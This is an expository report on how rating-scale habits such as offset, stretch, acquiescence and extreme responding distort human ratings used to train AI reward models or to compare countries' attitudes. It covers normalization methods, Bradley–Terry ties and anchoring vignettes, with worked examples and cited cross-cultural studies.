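# Normalizing Ratings across People and Cultures before Deriving Preferences for AI

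## What a rating records and how it becomes a preference

Normalizing ratings means rescaling people's scores to remove differences in how they use a rating scale, so that their opinions can be compared. Psychologists and market researchers have long done this. It now matters for artificial intelligence because AI developers ask large numbers of people to score chatbot answers, and pollsters ask people in many countries how far they agree with statements about AI. Developers usually turn these scores into a training signal, and pollsters usually turn them into a ranking of countries. But one rater gives 90 to any acceptable answer while another gives 90 only to exceptional ones, and rescaling to remove this difference can easily remove some of their opinion too.

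Most ratings are either Likert or scalar. A Likert rating is one of a few ordered, labelled categories, such as those from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A scalar rating is a number on a longer scale, such as 0 to 10, or a slider position recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

Likert categories have an order, but nobody has measured the distances between them. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) points out that an analyst could therefore relabel the categories 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing information. Relabeling can change how group averages compare, however. Suppose both members of one group answer 3, while the two members of another answer 1 and 5. Both groups average 3 with the usual labels, but with the new labels the averages are 7 and 21. Likert himself recommended summing or averaging answers to several related statements, and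 researchers still argue about whether the result is a proper measurement. For single statements, Syiem and Velloso find wide agreement that it is not. Sliders have a similar problem, because the step from 20 to 30 may not mean as much to a rater as the step from 80 to 90.

### Offset, stretch and thresholds

A small model helps to keep scale use and opinion apart. Let $u_{ij}$ stand for how good rater $i$ really finds item $j$. The score is then

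$$x_{ij} = a_i + b_i\,u_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the rater's offset, which sets how high their scores are in general. The stretch $b_i$, a positive number, is how many scale points the rater's score rises for each unit of evaluation. The last term is noise, which would differ if the same person scored the same item again next week. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits this line to people's scores for chatbot answers, replacing $u$ with the output of a reward model, which is a model trained on human judgments to score AI responses.

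For a Likert rating, the model also needs thresholds that cut the line into categories. The rater picks the category in which $x_{ij}$ falls, so five categories need four thresholds. *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) sets out the textbook version, in which everyone shares the same thresholds and the analyst estimates them from the data. Raising one rater's offset has the same effect as lowering all of that rater's thresholds by the same amount, so an analyst can model a shift as a change in either. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby, in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, keep the shared thresholds and give each respondent an individual location and scale. Their model still doesn't fit a person for whom "agree" covers most of the line and "strongly agree" only a small part. For such cases, *Modelling Ordinal Responses with Uncertainty* (2016) points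 to models in which the thresholds differ between hidden groups of respondents.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), respondents used an interactive slider to show how far apart they place neighbouring rating categories. Highly educated people reported slightly smaller distances at the lower end of the scale, but otherwise the differences were mostly idiosyncratic and had little connection to the usual demographic variables. Correcting for age or schooling would therefore miss most of the variation. The study left the question of whether culture is a better predictor to later work.

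Under this model, one rater's scores also cannot show whether that rater is generous or satisfied, however many scores there are. Adding a constant $c$ to all of the rater's evaluations and subtracting $b_i c$ from the offset leaves every score unchanged. Fischer and Milfont (2010) make the same point in *Standardization in psychological research*, noting that no objective indicator of a person's true level exists. Separating the two explanations requires something from outside the scores, which in practice is often just an assumption built into the normalization.

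### Response styles

A response style is a person's habit of using a scale in a certain way regardless of what the question asks. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review the main ones in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, and each fits fairly naturally into the model.

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. On a scale from disagreement to agreement, it appears as a raised offset. Fischer and Milfont give the example of a person who answers 4 out of 5 both to "I am out-going in social settings" and to a statement about being shy around people. A real opinion should move those two answers in opposite directions, but acquiescence raises both, so pairs of opposed statements reveal it. Raters of chatbot answers seldom see anything like a reversed statement, which makes a generous rater harder to detect.

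Extreme responding is a tendency to choose the end points of the scale. The model represents it as a large stretch around the middle of the scale, or as outer thresholds close to the centre, so that even a mild view is recorded as 1 or 5. Midpoint responding is the opposite tendency, represented as a small stretch or a very wide middle category. Extreme responding increases the variance of the scores, and midpoint responding reduces it. Both also shift the average unless favourable and unfavourable views balance. If most people like an answer, extreme responders raise its average, and their ratings on that item look the same as those of acquiescent responders.

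Response styles also create correlations between unrelated answers. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report a study by Baumgartner and Steenkamp in which health consciousness and ethnocentrism, two attitudes with no obvious link, correlated at 0.28. The correlation fell to 0.02 once the researchers controlled for response styles.

There is some evidence that offset and stretch are fixed traits of a person, since acquiescence in the same respondents proved stable over four years. But telephone interviews produce more agreement and more end-point answers than paper or web questionnaires do, so a correction estimated in one survey may not fit the same people in the next.

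### Three uses of ratings

Most work with ratings of AI puts them to one of three uses, and scale use does different damage in each.

A developer can train a model to predict the score itself by minimizing the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) call this regression-style reward modelling in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. If many raters' scores are pooled, the model learns to score roughly like the average rater, and Raj complains that this fit matches no individual annotator. A worse problem arises if the generous raters happen to score mostly medical questions, because the model will then learn that answers to medical questions are better.

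A developer can also turn ratings into comparisons by taking two answers that one person scored for the same question, recording the higher-scored one as the winner and discarding the numbers. What Wang and colleagues call Bradley–Terry-style training uses these comparisons.

Pollsters average the ratings within each country. A country's mean score is its mean offset plus the mean of stretch times evaluation, so two countries with identical opinions will have different means if their offsets differ. Harzing (2022) observes in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* that cross-country studies of attitudes generally rely on comparing mean Likert scores, although the countries differ in response style.

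### The Bradley–Terry model and its trouble with ties

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every response a hidden reward $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 at

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), stresses that comparisons can determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

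The resulting reward gap does not depend directly on the score gap, because a pair scored 90 against 20 and a pair scored 55 against 54 each enter as a single win. Some versions of the model multiply the reward gap by a number specific to each rater. This number resembles the stretch, but it measures how reliably a rater's choices follow the shared reward, and a person can use the whole slider and still choose erratically.

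The formula has no outcome for a tie, where a rater scores two items equally or so closely that no preference is recorded. Dropping tied pairs is the easiest remedy, but it makes raters look more decided than they were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two AI models. Ties were most common between models of nearly equal standing. With ties dropped, the 10th-percentile preference margin was 0.133, and detecting a margin of that size reliably took 186 judgments. When each tie counted as half a vote for each side, the margin fell to 0.105 and the number of judgments needed rose to 300.

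A different remedy is to extend the model. The Rao–Kupper version from 1967 adds a parameter $k$ greater than 1:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+k\,e^{r_2}}$$

The chance of the opposite preference has the same form with the responses swapped, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which applies the extension to AI-generated video, sets $k$ to 5, so the model gives two equally good videos a two-thirds chance of a tie. It justifies the change by arguing that the plain model often gives tied pairs sizeable reward gaps. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) objects that $k$ is one more setting to tune, that a reward model does not need to predict ties exactly, and that three outcomes are too few for the graded feedback companies already collect. Using a single $k$ also treats all raters as equally ready to call a tie, which is a strong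 assumption about people who use scales differently.

Some ties result from coarse scoring. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studies an AI judge, GPT-5, that could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about twenty values, so 67% of response pairs tied. On a matched set of 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9%. When the scores tied but a reference judgment favoured one response, direct comparison picked that response 78.5% of the time. A person who stays near the middle of a five-point scale will produce ties for the same reason.

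### Four normalizations

The usual corrections adjust one rater's scores at a time. In the formulas, $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of all of rater $i$'s scores.

| Method | New score | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | $x_{ij} - m_i$ | Gaps, in scale points | The rater's general level |
| Z-scoring | $(x_{ij} - m_i)/s_i$ | Relative sizes of the rater's gaps | Level and spread |
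| Range normalization | $(x_{ij} - \min_i)/(\max_i - \min_i)$ | Relative sizes of the rater's gaps | Level and spread, both judged from two scores |
| Rank conversion | Place in the rater's own order | Order and exact ties | Level, spread and all gap sizes |

Range normalization is easy to confuse with rescaling by the length of the printed scale, which turns a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 into 75%. Fischer and Milfont recommend that rescaling for making scores from different questionnaires comparable. It applies the same formula to every rater, so it doesn't remove differences in how raters use the scale.

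Substituting the model into the formulas shows what information the corrections remove. Without noise, centring yields $b_i(u_{ij}-\bar u_i)$, where $\bar u_i$ is the rater's average evaluation. This removes the offset, as intended, but also any information about whether the rater thinks well of the items overall. Z-scoring cancels the stretch too, but it also divides by the real spread of the rater's opinions, so someone who finds all the answers about equally good appears to have opinions as strong as everyone else's. Noise makes this worse. If a rater sees no difference between the answers and their scores vary only at random, z-scoring scales that random variation up to the same spread as everyone else's scores.

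Fischer and Milfont illustrate the loss of level with a mouse and an elephant. If we standardize body measurements within each animal, the mouse may appear to have the longer tail, because its tail is longer relative to the rest of its body. They also show that centring creates correlations. A person's centred scores must sum to zero, so a high score on one item forces lower ones elsewhere, and with $k$ items of equal variance the average correlation becomes $-1/(k-1)$. For five items that is −0.25, regardless of people's opinions. When they standardized the answers of 150 students to a 50-item personality questionnaire in this way, they could adequately recover only two of its five known dimensions.

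As an example, two invented raters, Ana and Ben, each score four chatbot answers, A to D, on a slider. Both raters' evaluations of the answers are −7, −1, 1 and 7. Ana has an offset of 50 and a stretch of 5, Ben has an offset of 75 and a stretch of 1, and there is no noise.

| | Ana: A, B, C, D | Ben: A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 15, 45, 55, 85 | 68, 74, 76, 82 |
| Centring | −35, −5, 5, 35 | −7, −1, 1, 7 |
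| Z-scoring | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 |
| Range normalization | 0, 0.43, 0.57, 1 | 0, 0.43, 0.57, 1 |
| Rank conversion | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Centring gives the two raters the same average but leaves Ana's gaps five times as wide as the other rater's. Z-scoring and range normalization make their ratings identical, which is correct here because the two agree. Rank conversion also makes their ratings identical, but it puts B and C as far apart as C and D, though neither rater considers those gaps equal.

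Suppose instead that Ben uses the slider exactly as Ana does, with offset 50 and stretch 5, and that his evaluations are 3.6, 4.8, 5.2 and 6.4. He likes all four answers and sees little difference between them. His raw scores are again 68, 74, 76 and 82. Z-scoring changes them as it did before, but this time it erases a real disagreement with Ana about answer A.

### Order, gaps and averages

Rescaling one person's scores doesn't change their order of preference as long as higher scores stay higher. If Ben puts D above C, he still does after centring, z-scoring, range normalization or rank conversion. Ana and Ben each supply the same six comparisons under every row of the table. A developer who only wants to know which of two answers the same person preferred therefore has no reason to normalize.

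Raj proves a version of this for reward models. Rescaling the model's output separately for each rater, with a positive slope, cannot change how accurately the model picks the preferred answer in a pair. It can improve only measures that depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

Those sizes matter because the next stage of training uses rewards as quantities. The standard method, as Liu and colleagues describe it, raises the expected reward of a language model's answers while penalizing distance from the starting model, with a penalty weight of $\tau$. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{(r_1-r_2)/\tau}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two answers' rewards. If one reward model reproduces Ana's scores, another reproduces Ben's, and $\tau$ is 14, training multiplies the odds of D against A by about 148 with Ana's rewards and by 2.7 with Ben's.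 Ana and Ben rank the answers in the same order, and the factors differ only because Ana spreads her scores more widely. A constant added to the rewards of all answers to one question cancels out of the formula, so an offset is harmless as long as one person scored all of them. It does not cancel if Ana scored A and Ben scored D.

Converting ratings to ranks also changes the gaps between them, which can make learning seem more accurate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) started with a known reward, made a second version that kept the responses in the same order but spaced them evenly, and generated comparisons from both. Learning from the evenly spaced version was clearly more accurate, especially on pairs that had been close together. But the gain came from an easier problem, because even spacing makes the simulated judges more consistent on those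 pairs. Converting real ratings to ranks does not make raters any surer about two answers they can barely tell apart.

Thresholds can make preferences depend on how people use the scale, even when only the order seems to count. If a developer treats any gap under 10 points as a tie, Ana keeps all six of her comparisons and Ben keeps one, D over A. Choosing pairs by their absolute scores has a similar effect. *AIR* (2025) finds that training pairs scored 9 against 7 work better than pairs scored 3 against 1, and its high group includes only pairs whose preferred response scored at least 8. Applied to human raters with different offsets, that rule would favour pairs from generous raters over pairs from strict ones.

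Coarse categories erase differences between ratings before any analysis begins. Dividing the slider into five equal Likert categories turns Ana's answers into 1, 3, 3 and 5, and Ben's into 4, 4, 4 and 5. Ben's order among A, B and C is lost, and no normalization can recover it.

Averages across people are the most affected by differences in scale use, because they combine everyone's offset and stretch. Raters who spread their scores widely have more influence on a raw average, and any normalization that evens out the spread shifts influence between raters. A person's centred scores always average to zero, and centring within each country likewise sets every country's overall mean to zero. Only relative comparisons remain, such as whether Brazilians rate one item higher than their other items. The choice among milder corrections also matters. *An Examination of Different Scale Usage Correction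 Procedures* (2020) compared several on cross-cultural data and found that mean levels varied with the procedure.

Estimating a correction is also error-prone. With four ratings per person, the uncertainty in a rater's mean is about half the rater's standard deviation. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful". Wang and Shah show that ratings can still provide useful information beyond rankings, contrary to a common view, even if each rater's scale is an unknown, arbitrary increasing function.

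Wang and Shah's simplest case has two reviewers and two papers, with each reviewer randomly assigned one paper. Rankings are useless here because neither reviewer has seen both papers. Their method picks the higher-scored paper with a probability that starts at one half and grows with the score gap. Suppose one reviewer is lenient and the other strict. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it might score 0.9 and the other paper 0.1. If the strict reviewer gets the better paper, it might score 0.3 and the other paper 0.7. The gap is wider when the better paper has the higher score, and that holds for any pair of increasing scales. With one of the rules they suggest for how the probability grows, the method is right about 54% of the time in this example, compared with 50% for guessing. This small advantage depends on random assignment, which gives each reviewer an equal chance of scoring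 either paper. A comparison between countries has no random assignment, since the Brazilian scores always come from Brazilian raters.

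## How countries differ in using rating scales, and a test with fictional people

Surveys on subjects other than AI show that people in different countries use rating scales differently, although the size of the difference depends on how one measures it. Ranking countries by their average ratings of AI assumes that people everywhere use a scale in roughly the same way.

Researchers usually measure extreme responding by counting how many of a person's answers fall on an end point of the scale. Peterson, Rhi-Perez and Albaum, in *A Cross-National Comparison of Extreme Response Style Measures*, compared this count with four alternatives, including the standard deviation of a person's answers, using data on 6,146 people from 36 countries. The count was slightly more reliable and slightly better at distinguishing respondents. Higher counts were associated with more variance in an attitude measure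 but not with a higher or lower mean, as expected when opinions fall on both sides of the midpoint.

Acquiescence is harder to measure, because people also agree with statements they believe. Some researchers count how often a person agrees with both of two opposed statements, and others average a person's answers across many unrelated items. Researchers who count "agree" answers must decide whether to include "strongly agree". *Response Styles and Personality Traits* (He, Bartram and colleagues) leaves it out, because including it turns acquiescence into a weak form of extreme responding. The paper calculated country scores both ways on six international surveys, and the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.66 on average.

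*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* summarizes Harzing's 2006 study of 26 countries, which found clear regional clusters. Northern and Western Europeans showed less acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, than Southern Europeans and most Latin Americans, with France in between. Respondents in China and Hong Kong often chose the middle of the scale and seldom the ends, while those in Malaysia and India did nearly the reverse. Japan had the lowest acquiescence and the most midpoint answers of all 26 countries. Within Malaysia, ethnic Chinese respondents generally fell between Malays and respondents in mainland China and Hong Kong, so a single correction for the whole country would fit neither group. In a follow-up study, moving from five to seven scale points reduced the differences in extreme and midpoint responding but had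 very little effect on acquiescence. Asking people to rank the options removed the differences in all three.

Most of the variation in how people use rating scales is between people in the same country. In He and colleagues' data on 184,433 respondents in 26 countries, differences between countries account for 15% of the variance in extreme responding, 10% in midpoint responding and 6% in acquiescence. Applying one correction per country therefore leaves most differences in scale use uncorrected.

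### Two question formats in 55 cultural groups

In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues compared two survey formats among 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. In the Likert format, people rated 19 statements on a six-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", and nearly half the statements were worded in the opposite direction to the others. In the portrait format, people read short descriptions of 21 people with different values and rated how similar each one was to themselves, also on a six-point scale. The researchers used the average answer to measure acquiescence and the number of end-point answers to measure extremity.

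| Group | Acquiescence, Likert | Acquiescence, portraits | Extremity, Likert (of 19) | Extremity, portraits (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, mainland | 3.50 | 3.55 | 3.82 | 3.02 |
| Uganda, Baganda | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.15 | 3.07 |
| Thailand | 3.51 | 4.40 | 2.58 | 4.27 |
| Peru, urban | 3.86 | 4.13 | 1.72 | 4.05 |
| Peru, rural | 4.01 | 3.91 | 6.93 | 7.41 |
| Namibia, Damara | 3.64 | 4.30 | 8.49 | 9.43 |
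| All 55 groups | 3.63 | 4.08 | 5.38 | 5.79 |

Groups that responded more extremely to Likert statements also tended to do so with portraits, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two scores, but the correlation for acquiescence was only 0.11. For example, the Baganda of Uganda had the sixth-highest acquiescence of the 55 groups on Likert statements and the fourth-lowest on portraits.

On Likert statements, acquiescence was higher in groups that favoured harmony, similarity to others and openness to influence, perhaps because agreeing is the safer and more polite answer, whereas on portraits it was higher in groups that valued self-reliance and a consistent self. The two sets of items also differed in content, which might explain some of this. Smith and colleagues reply that content should then have changed the results for extreme responding as well, but those results hardly changed. Diamantopoulos,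 Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, also found that national differences in response style change with the form of the question. A country's acquiescence score from one questionnaire is therefore a poor basis for correcting ratings from another.

Published scores of national culture don't reliably predict how people use rating scales either. *Using item response theory to measure extreme response style in marketing research* (2008) fitted a statistical model to the answers of 12,506 consumers in 26 countries. He and colleagues cite it as evidence that extreme responding is more common in individualist countries, but they also cite one study that found the opposite and another that found no link. In their own data, they found less extreme responding in individualist countries.

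### Rating 30 fictional people

With all these measures, real differences between people can look like differences in how they use the scale. A person who picks many end points may hold strong views, and people in some countries may really vary more than people in others on whatever the survey asks about. Mõttus, Allik and colleagues (2012), in *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries*, avoided this problem by having everyone rate the same invented people.

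The study was about conscientiousness, the personality trait of being orderly, responsible and self-controlled. On average, people in poorer countries with shorter life expectancy rate themselves as more conscientious, even though more conscientious individuals tend to have better outcomes. Some researchers therefore suspect that the country averages are wrong.

The participants were 2,965 university students in 20 countries, divided into 22 samples because Beijing, Changchun and Hong Kong each counted separately. Each student first rated themselves on six scales with five positions, such as one running from "spontaneous, careless, thoughtless" to "cautious, reflective, careful". The students then rated 30 fictional people on the same scales. Each scale had five descriptions, ranging from very low to very high on the trait. Everyone read about the same 30 people, so differences between the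 people rated could not explain why some students chose the end points more often than others.

From these 30 ratings the researchers computed an index of extreme responding for each student. With $n_1$ to $n_5$ as the number of times a student used each position, it is

$$ER = \frac{n_1+n_5}{n_1+n_2+n_4+n_5}$$

A separate index measures neutral responding as the share of all ratings that fall on the middle position. The researchers excluded four students who chose the middle for 26 or more of the 30 people, assuming they had answered carelessly.

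When the researchers split the descriptions into two sets of 15, students who often chose end points in one set tended to do so in the other, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.59. This held for both ends of the scale. Average extreme responding ranged from 0.49 in Hong Kong to 0.72 in Changchun, so the lowest and highest samples were both Chinese. It was also low in South Korea, Germany and Japan, and high in Burkina Faso, Poland and the Philippines. Translation cannot explain all of these differences, because Beijing and Hong Kong used the same Chinese text but scored 0.64 and 0.49.

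In nearly all samples the average self-rating leaned towards the conscientious side, so a preference for the end points of the scale pushes a sample's mean up. Samples with more extreme responding had higher self-rated conscientiousness, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Among individual students the correlation was only 0.20.

The researchers then used regression to remove the part of the self-ratings that the two indices predicted. Individual students' scores barely changed, and the corrected scores correlated with the originals at 0.98. The order of the 22 sample averages changed more, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between the original and corrected orders. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest conscientiousness and rank 22 the highest.

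| Sample | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 4 |
| South Korea | 2 | 9 |
| Hong Kong | 9 | 20 |
| Germany | 10 | 18 |
| Malaysia | 12 | 5 |
| United States | 13 | 12 |
| Changchun | 18 | 11 |
| Burkina Faso | 21 | 15 |
| Benin | 22 | 22 |

This is a large reshuffle, but its size is weak evidence that the correction was right. The residuals from a regression correlate with the original variable at $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the share of variance that the regression predicts. A predictor that correlates with the variable at 0.20 therefore leaves residuals that correlate with it at 0.98, while a predictor that correlates at 0.70 leaves residuals that correlate at 0.71. Adding the index of neutral responding lowers the 0.71 slightly. The reshuffle would be the same whether extreme responding had inflated the self-ratings or living among conscientious people had made students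 more inclined to choose end points.

Mõttus and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the first explanation is more plausible. They can describe how extreme responding would raise the averages, but they see no reason why conscientious people would prefer end points. Caution is part of conscientiousness, and cautious people would be expected to avoid strong judgments about someone they know only from a few lines of text.

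The researchers also find the uncorrected link between conscientiousness and national wealth too strong to believe. Before the correction, the samples' conscientiousness had a rank correlation of −0.71 with income per head, which would mean that one accounts for half the variation in the other. The correction weakened this correlation to −0.33, and the correlation with life expectancy from −0.65 to −0.26. But with only 22 samples, neither corrected figure differs reliably from zero. And because extreme responding is more common in poorer countries, removing it would weaken the link with wealth even if extreme responding were a genuine part of conscientiousness.

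A measure of conscientiousness that doesn't use rating scales could settle the matter, but no good one exists for comparing countries. Ratings by acquaintances would not help, since acquaintances share the local habits in using scales. All the participants were students, and a scale with seven or nine points might have produced different results.

### Anchoring vignettes step by step

Mõttus and colleagues used the fictional people to count how often respondents chose the end points of the scale. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) had introduced such descriptions, called anchoring vignettes, in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They used them to correct self-ratings more directly, by comparing each person's answer about themselves with the same person's answers about the fictional people.

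Their main example is political efficacy, the sense of having some influence over government. The interviewer first asks respondents how much say they have in getting the government to address issues that interest them, with five possible answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then hear about usually five to seven fictional people, in random order, and answer the same question about each. In this example, all the fictional people lack clean drinking water. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and is likely to win. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses cannot vote, believes nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

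The analyst then discards the numbers and records only where the respondent's answer about themselves falls among their answers about the fictional people. With two fictional people, Moses and Jane, there are five possible places: below Moses, level with Moses, between the two, level with Jane, and above Jane. In general, $J$ vignettes give $2J+1$ places. Suppose Ana and Ben, the two invented raters from the previous section, answer as follows.

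| | Moses | Jane | Self | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 (between Moses and Jane) |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 (above Jane) |

Ana rates her own say higher than Ben rates his, but she thinks she has less say than Jane, while Ben thinks he has more say than Jane. If Jane's situation is the same for both of them, Ben has more say than Ana.

King and colleagues also give a simplified version that shows what the vignettes contribute. It assumes, as the model in the previous section did, that a score equals the rater's offset plus the stretch times the true level. If Moses's level is set at 0 and Jane's at 1, a rater's score for Moses equals the offset, and the gap between Jane and Moses equals the stretch. The rater's own level is then

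$$u_{\text{self}} = \frac{x_{\text{self}} - x_{\text{Moses}}}{x_{\text{Jane}} - x_{\text{Moses}}}$$

which is 0.67 for Ana and 2 for Ben. Range normalization uses the same formula, with the rater's own lowest and highest scores in place of Moses and Jane. Those two scores can reflect real likes and dislikes, whereas the fictional cases are meant to stand at the same level for everyone.

*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* uses three vignettes to turn five-point self-ratings into seven places, and notes that people often rate two of the fictional people equally or put them in an unexpected order. King and colleagues treat a wrong order as a tie, and a tie can leave a range of possible places for a respondent instead of one. Asking everybody about every vignette is also expensive. Their statistical model solves both problems by estimating the thresholds between answer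 categories from country, age, sex and education, so only some respondents need to hear the vignettes.

King and colleagues tried the method on 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican states. Mexican voters had recently removed a long-ruling party in a free election, and nothing comparable had happened in China, yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government. In a standard model that adjusted for age, sex and education, China scored 0.670 standard deviations above Mexico, but it scored 0.364 below after the vignette correction. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses, a character in the vignettes. Chinese respondents needed much less influence to choose "little say" over "no say at all".

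King and colleagues had no independent measure of political efficacy to confirm the reversal, but they could check the method on eyesight. They asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across a road, and gave half of them an eye-chart test. The test showed clearly worse vision in China. The raw answers showed practically no difference between the countries, but the vignette-corrected answers showed worse vision in China by 0.463 standard deviations. This is good evidence for the method, although eyesight is a concrete ability that can be physically tested, unlike opinions about AI.

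### What the vignettes assume

The correction works only if everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level, an assumption called vignette equivalence. This assumption failed when King and colleagues considered describing a healthy person as someone who can run 20 km. Some people interviewed in sub-Saharan Africa thought wanting to run that far was odd or even a sign of mental illness, so they saw this person as less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

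The test also works only if respondents judge the fictional people by the same standard they apply to themselves, a condition called response consistency. Someone who feels inferior to the fictional people might require more influence to describe themselves as having "a lot of say" than to describe those people that way.

*Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions on people over 50 in eight African and Asian countries. It compared their ratings of mobility and cognition with objective tests. Both assumptions failed between countries. Vignette equivalence held within most of the African countries but failed within most of the Asian ones. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) also describes violations as common, and tries pictures in place of text.

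Better writing cannot entirely fix this, because adding detail to support one assumption can undermine the other. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a study of patients' quality of life, explains that a detailed description helps everyone imagine the same case. But each added detail also makes the fictional person less like the reader, who may then judge that person by a different standard.

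Mõttus and colleagues avoided part of the problem by counting how often students chose the end points of the scale. Their index assumes that students favor end points to the same degree when rating themselves and the fictional people, but it doesn't require them to apply the same standard of conscientiousness to both. Extreme responding in the two tasks correlated only weakly among individuals (0.26) but more strongly among sample averages (0.71). The index also assumes that the 30 fictional people seem about equally extreme in every country. An earlier analysis of the same data used the vignettes to look for national differences in standards of conscientiousness and found little sign of them.

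Vignette equivalence is even harder to achieve for preferences about AI. A developer could ask every rater to score the same ten chatbot answers and use those scores to estimate offset and stretch. But raters may disagree about how good a chatbot answer is, whereas Moses's lack of influence is a fact of the story. Common items could work if nearly everyone would judge them alike, such as a correct sum and an obviously wrong one. If the answers were about religion or politics, the developer would mistake real disagreement for a difference in scale use.

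### Error or a way of communicating

He and colleagues argue that scale use, which this report has so far treated only as something to remove, is "more about substance than nuisance". They compared response styles from six international surveys with country averages on a forced-choice personality test, based on 113,480 working adults in 39 countries. People taking the test choose between statements in groups of three, so they cannot agree with everything or stay in the middle. He and colleagues reason that if response styles were only habits of scale use, they should be unrelated to the results of such a test.

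He and colleagues combined the response styles into one factor. People at the high end choose the end points of the scale and present themselves favourably, while people at the low end stay near the middle. Countries that scored higher on this factor were more competitive on the personality test and less modest, democratic and affiliative. Competitiveness still predicted the factor after allowing for economic development and individualism. They conclude that correcting for response styles would remove valid information about personality.

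The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The links between response styles and the broad personality traits varied considerably between questionnaires, and the test takers were being assessed at work. A response habit can also come from personality without being an opinion about the thing rated. If competitive people express everything more forcefully, their emphatic approval of an AI system may reflect their competitiveness more than their opinion of the system. The practical advice from He and colleagues is more limited and easier to accept. They advise against correcting for response styles when measuring dominance, competitiveness or similar traits.

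Harzing's later work offers a better reason for caution. It found that people who had learned more about national differences gave more extreme answers to questions about typical behaviour in two countries, probably because they were more confident. An answer at the end of the scale can therefore express certainty, and a correction that treats every such answer as a habit will remove that certainty too.

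Major surveys differ in whether they correct for response style. Smith and colleagues report that the cross-cultural psychologists Hofstede and Schwartz standardize each respondent's answers, while the World Values Survey does not correct for acquiescence and so implicitly treats it as part of the values it measures. Smith and colleagues would normally correct for both acquiescence and extreme responding before comparing means, but they warn that standardizing each respondent's answers can overcorrect when response style is related to the attitude being studied.

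Suppose people in two countries rate three statements: that AI will improve medicine, that it will create jobs and that its makers deserve trust. The averages are 4.5, 4.0 and 3.5 in one country and 3.5, 3.0 and 2.5 in the other. After centring within persons, both countries have averages of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The data fit two explanations of the original one-point gap equally well. If the gap came from acquiescence, centring has correctly shown that the countries agree. If it came from real enthusiasm in the country with higher scores, centring has removed the main finding.

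The choice of questions can matter more here than the choice of theory. All three statements favour AI, so a person's mean reflects both support for AI and any habit of agreeing, and centring removes both. If half the statements were critical of AI, consistent supporters and consistent opponents would both average close to the midpoint, and a high mean would point to acquiescence. Removing the mean would then lose little information about attitudes, unless the attitude goes with a readiness to agree, as trust in authorities might. In that case, Smith and colleagues recommend a statistical model that estimates acquiescence separately and lets it correlate with the attitudes, but this also requires reversed statements.

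### Z-scored ratings of AI-generated music

Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, give an example of what remains after ratings are standardized within each person. They used a version of MusicGen, a text-to-music model, fine-tuned to express tastes, and generated short clips from the prompts sweet, sour, bitter and salty. They had 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan listen to some of the clips and rate each one from 1 to 5 on twelve descriptors, including the four tastes, hot, cold, and emotions such as fear. Each person gave 36 ratings.

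The average Japanese rating was 2.69, compared with 1.98 in Argentina and 1.97 in Italy. End points made up 26% of the Japanese ratings and nearly half of those in the other two countries. Spanio and colleagues call the higher Japanese average acquiescence, which seems to conflict with Harzing's finding that Japan had the lowest acquiescence of 26 countries. Midpoint responding could explain both results. Most descriptors don't fit a given clip, so most ratings are low, and a person who stays near 3 will have a higher average than one who readily answers 1.

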